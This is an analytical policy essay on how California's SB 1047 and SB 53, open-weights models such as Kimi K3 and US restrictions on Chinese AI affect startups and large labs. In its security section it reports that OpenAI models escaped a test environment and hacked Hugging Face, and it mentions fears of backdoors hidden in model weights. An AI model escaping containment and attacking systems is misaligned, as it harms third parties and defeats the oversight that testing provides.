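Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill never became law, and Chinese developers now publish the best open models anyway. American open models therefore fell behind for other reasons, though the bill might have widened the gap.

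### Did the bill favour the largest labs?

Most of the largest developers opposed SB 1047. Google, Meta and OpenAI were against it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic had first asked for changes, and Mowshowitz reports that many of the August amendments followed its suggestions.

This is some evidence against the idea that SB 1047 would have helped incumbents, since companies usually know what is good for them. It doesn't settle the question, because a rule can cost a large company money and cost its rivals more. If the tests, audits and legal advice came to $3 million per model, to pick a figure for illustration, they would add 0.5% to the cost of a $600 million model but 3% to the cost of a $100 million one. Astral Codex Ten guessed that testing would add less than 1% for a model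 of the next generation, and noted that all the big companies except Meta already did something similar. Companies training smaller models would have paid nothing. So the burden would have been greatest for medium-sized labs just above the threshold, and minimal for the startups in Lowe's campaign.

The difference between open and closed models matters more. The bill's main duties didn't distinguish between them, but a developer can't monitor or withdraw weights it has published, so the duty of care would have been easier for OpenAI to meet than for Meta.

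If Meta had held back its best models, startups would have had to choose between closed models and weaker open ones. The AI Alliance, an industry and research coalition that IBM and Meta launched, warned that the bill would "increase reliance on proprietary systems". In the earlier worked example, this raises Q, the cost of the open model's faults, which lets the owner of a closed model charge more. The size of the increase would depend on what developers could build for under $100 million. Understanding AI noted that mid-sized models were already outperforming the previous generation's largest ones, and that developers might never need to cross the threshold. In that case the bill would have done little to harm open models or improve safety.

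So the entrenchment argument is plausible in a narrower form than the one in YC's letter. The bill might have strengthened the labs that sell closed models, but partly by weakening Meta, itself a large incumbent. OpenAI and Google opposed it anyway, perhaps because they expected its direct burdens on them to outweigh any gain from a weaker Meta.

The June version of SB 1047 required anyone selling access to a covered model to publish a uniform price schedule, and barred unlawful discrimination and noncompetitive conduct over price or access. This provision would have helped protect startups that rented a model from a possible competitor, and it resembled the rules against self-preferencing that Lowe supports elsewhere. Legislators removed the provision in August. The extracts from YC's letter in the press don't mention it.

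### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, based on their recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes it as "much narrower than its predecessor". According to Wiener's office, it requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It also sets up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers carried over from SB 1047. The law has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published safety plans and incident reports.

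Both laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This protects startups more securely than SB 1047's thresholds would have, because a young company can raise $100 million to train a model long before it earns $500 million a year. But a small company with a very dangerous model also escapes those duties.

SB 53 also avoids most of the problem for open weights. Meta can publish a safety plan and report incidents without controlling anyone else's copy of its model, and the law has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The reasoning in YC's 2024 letter suggests that little tech should find such a law much easier to accept, though this is an inference and not a position to attribute to Lowe.

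Developers have continued to publish very large models since SB 53 took effect. One example is Kimi K3, but its developer, Moonshot, is Chinese, so the release is weak evidence about the effect of a Californian law. Even a complete count of American releases would be a poor test of what critics feared about SB 1047 in 2024. They thought Meta would stop publishing models if it were responsible for modified versions, and SB 53 does not include that responsibility.

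## Have open-weights models given startups a way around the largest labs?

Open-weights models have given startups a way around the largest labs for some kinds of work, mostly because of Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba. As a result, the debate is now about national security as well as competition.

### How many startups use open models?

The most repeated estimate is that nearly 80% of US startups build applications on Chinese models. Cotton (2026), a Republican senator from Arkansas, cited it to the Commerce Secretary, with a footnote to a March 2026 report on the website of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The number probably comes from a remark that Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, made to *The Economist* in 2025. Casado was talking only about startups that used open models, and guessed from his impression of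 the companies he meets that there was an 80% chance they had picked a Chinese one. If a quarter of all startups used open models, his guess would mean that only a fifth of all startups used Chinese ones.

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose, counts how much each model is used. According to *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an essay by Foundation Capital, a venture firm that backs AI startups, Chinese open-weights models held nine of the top ten places on OpenRouter in July 2026. Their share of the text that US firms processed there had passed 60%, up from under 10% at the start of 2025. But OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch models, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic. The figures also measure volume, which favors cheap models because they get the bulk work.

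Some companies divide their work between the two kinds of model. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash, the delivery company, plans to keep its most sensitive tasks with a US provider and send routine analysis to Chinese open-weights models, which are far cheaper. Foundation Capital expects the whole market to divide work this way, with the leading labs keeping the hardest jobs but losing most of the volume.

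The savings matter a lot to a young company. Foundation Capital says the cost of running models has pushed many AI startups' gross margins down to 45%, which leaves 45 cents of each dollar of revenue for engineers and sales, compared with 80 cents at a software company with 80% margins. The 45% margins suggest that open models haven't yet made AI cheap for the startups that depend on it.

### Cursor's model

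The best-known example is Cursor. Its Composer 2 model is built on Kimi K2.5 and, according to Tunguz, costs an eighth as much as the best models. At that ratio, a customer who spends $8,000 a month on a top closed model would pay $1,000 for the same amount of work from Composer 2. The customer would save money unless the weaker model's mistakes cost more than $7,000 a month.

Cursor's position also resembles Yelp's. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models to companies like Cursor and also sell coding tools that compete with it. With its own adapted weights, Cursor has a product that neither lab can withdraw or reprice.

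Cursor is a poor guide to what a typical startup can do, though, because it is a $50 billion company, according to Tunguz (2026) in *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative*. It has also replaced one kind of dependence with another, since it will want a successor to Kimi K2.5 and Moonshot has no obligation to publish one.

### Three weeks without Fable

In June 2026, customers of two closed models suddenly lost access to them. Anthropic had just released the frontier models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when, on 12 June, the Commerce Department required it to suspend foreign users' access to both, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Kerry's *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) describes the order as covering foreign nationals. Anthropic took the models offline for everyone,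 presumably because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality. Engine, which represents startups, adds that Anthropic had worked with the government before the release, and that some observers thought the security concerns applied equally to other companies' models.

YC and its allies usually warn about an owner who raises prices or cuts off a competitor. In this case, the government intervened, and its order hurt the owner too. A startup running its own copy of an open-weights model would have been unaffected, but so would one with a second closed supplier, because the order applied only to Anthropic.

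In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, predicted that Chinese models, especially open ones, would be "an attractive back-up" for some uses. Fortune reports that senators including Kirsten Gillibrand later warned that foreign customers would hedge in this way if US models could disappear with little notice. By then, officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese models too.

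### Kimi K3 and the startups' letter

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. It cost about a third as much as the leading American models, according to Weber and Renbarger, and came first in some coding tests. Demand was so high that Moonshot had to stop accepting new customers within days. Moonshot didn't publish the weights until 27 July, so for its first eleven days K3 was in effect a closed model with a single overloaded supplier. Once the weights were out, any hosting company with enough chips could offer it.

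On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived efforts inside the administration to keep Chinese models out. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have cut off US access to them without a licence. According to The Decoder, officials had also discussed security warnings and an executive order imposing security requirements and liability on US companies that host Chinese models. Rules for hosts could work almost as well as a ban, because few startups can run a model as large as K3 themselves.

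Two days later, 179 startups wrote to the administration through a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) quotes their argument that cutting them off from foreign models would "stifle competition, entrench incumbents, and function as a tax on intelligence". They also wanted world-leading American open models, according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that one member, Suhail Doshi of the startup Particle, predicted a ban would "instantly" kill hundreds of companies. He then said everyone would have to spend money on Anthropic, which suggests many would survive with thinner margins.

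The association asked for targeted safeguards instead of a ban. Its executive director, Harry Godfrey, wanted "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer", meaning the lightest measure that addresses real security concerns without raising costs or blocking access. That aim is reasonable, but it leaves open which measure would achieve it.

YC signed the letter, but Lowe's role is unclear. Weber and Renbarger report that leaders from YC and Yelp, his current and former employers, were among those forming the group. Lawson (2026), in *Harry Godfrey (Little Tech Association)*, introduces Godfrey as a co-founder, and by October Godfrey claimed the group had more than 240 members. None of these accounts names Lowe as a founder, signatory or spokesman, so the letter is direct evidence of YC's position but not of his.

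The entrenchment claim is stronger here than it was against SB 1047, which would have affected most startups only if Meta had stopped publishing its models. Limits on Chinese models would have taken away models that startups were already using, and some of the lost business would have gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Weber and Renbarger also quote Dean Ball, a policy leader at OpenAI, who expected the government to impose "large amounts of regulatory risk" on users of Chinese models rather than a ban. They couldn't tell whether he was predicting this or hoping for it. A large company can pay lawyers to assess that risk, but a startup might just choose another model.

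A White House official dismissed reports of a ban as "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's voluntary framework for frontier AI, issued in August, left out open models. On 15 November the Commerce Department announced an interim rule to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting advanced American chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman welcomed the rule, saying it closed a loophole that China had exploited for years.

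American startups can still use K3, but they may wait longer for its successor. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) predicts that the gap between Moonshot's releases will grow from six months to a year or more, and that another Chinese lab, Z.AI, may delay a model due in November until 2027. These delays would give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to keep their customers. So a security rule could weaken competition from open-weights models without mentioning them.

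### Which incumbents do open weights restrain?

On 24 July, YC also signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter whose 25 original signatories included Microsoft and Meta. Google and OpenAI signed the next day. YC had now signed the same letter as three of the five companies it had wanted California to regulate that spring.

None of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, although Microsoft's cloud does resell OpenAI's. For most of them, a model is something they buy or something that increases demand for their other products.

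In the earlier example, a startup that leaves its closed supplier still pays $30,000 a month to run the open model. That money goes to a hosting company and, through it, to data-centre owners and chipmakers. Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider use of open-weights models could increase Nvidia's sales. Forlini (2026) adds in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by designing their own chips, so Nvidia has good reason to want other customers.

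Bill Gurley, a former venture capitalist, wrote that nearly everyone in AI has a reason to prefer open models except "the big incumbents Anthropic and OpenAI", as quoted in Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players*. He is roughly right about who benefits, but "nearly everyone" includes Nvidia and Microsoft, which are also incumbents and which open weights probably make richer. The investment arms of large companies also supplied almost 90% of the venture money that went into AI firms in the first part of 2026, according to PitchBook figures that Weber and Renbarger cite. If Lowe's concern is choke points, open weights reduce dependence on the companies that make models but leave dependence on chip and cloud companies about the same.

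OpenAI's signature is harder to interpret. By signing, OpenAI and Google left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three depend on, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Foundation Capital, citing reports that OpenAI had lobbied against Chinese open models, thinks OpenAI gave up very little by signing. The letter doesn't mention China, so a company could sign it and still favour limits on K3. Forlini's more charitable explanation is that, after what happened to Anthropic in June, OpenAI may simply not want the government deciding which models companies can offer.

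### Security and copying

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the opposing case in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weights models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepted that they strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect US labs from competition but do nothing about criminals or hostile governments.

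Amodei wanted three other measures: tighter controls on chips for China, a crackdown on large-scale copying of American models, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Foundation Capital goes too far in saying these "amount to something close" to a ban. A startup could keep using K3 under the first two measures, and under the third if K3 passed the tests. But chip controls reduce the supply of future open models, and Anthropic benefits commercially from that whether or not it is the aim.

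Amodei's concern about open weights is that nobody can withdraw them if they turn out to be dangerous. The industry letter concedes this but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. An incident that July supports this argument for cybersecurity. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When its security team tried to investigate with American closed models, the models' safeguards blocked part of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. The team ran a Chinese open model on its own machines instead. But Amodei worries more about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years.

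A joint British and American government evaluation found K3 significantly less capable of carrying out cyberattacks than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). That is limited evidence about what the next release will be able to do.

Cotton also warns that developers of Chinese models could hide backdoors in the weights, and says audits offer only limited assurance. He claims that Chinese models write less secure code for American users, and points out that defence contractors use Cursor. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* adds that K3 and similar models lack guardrails. In reply, Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that anyone, including government evaluators, can test published weights, and that restrictions would only make the models harder for Americans to study. Testing can find many faults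 but may miss a well-hidden backdoor. Cotton wants to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese models while encouraging American open ones. That is fairly close to the targeted approach Godfrey asked for, and it would let startups without government customers keep using Chinese models.

The alleged copying is distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable and trained K3 on Nvidia servers it was not allowed to have. If he meant Fable 5, Moonshot would have had to work quickly, because that model had been on sale for a total of less than three weeks when K3 appeared. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot and two other Chinese labs of distilling its models on an industrial scale.

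YC and the other signatories of the industry letter defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying. Amodei said he agreed with that part. Engine points out that distillation is a way to train a model and open release is a way to distribute one, so closed labs can distil too. Proof against Moonshot would justify penalising Moonshot, though the penalties might also hurt startups that use K3.

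Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. If so, the open models that hold down the labs' prices depend partly on research the labs fund with what they charge, which is awkward for the competition argument. Weber and Renbarger think the labs deserve the derision they got for complaining, since they trained on other people's work without permission or payment. That may be fair, but it doesn't explain who would pay for the next frontier model if copies took most of the revenue.

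### Will anyone keep publishing?

Khan warned in 2024 about firms that open first and close later, and Chinese labs could well do the same. Foundation Capital attributes their openness to weak API sales at home and Western companies' reluctance to buy from them directly, which make free weights one of the few ways to reach the rest of the world. A lab that became rich and trusted enough to sell abroad would have less reason to give its best model away.

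American labs face the opposite incentive. A lab that publishes a frontier model spends billions on it and then lets other companies sell it. American alternatives include Nvidia's Nemotron models, open models from OpenAI, and a first release in July from Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief. Reflection AI, valued at $25 billion, had yet to release anything when Axios surveyed the field that month. Foundation Capital wants public funding of $10 billion a year for five years, spread over ten university projects. That would not pay for a race to the absolute frontier, it says, but it might produce models good enough for most startups to build on.
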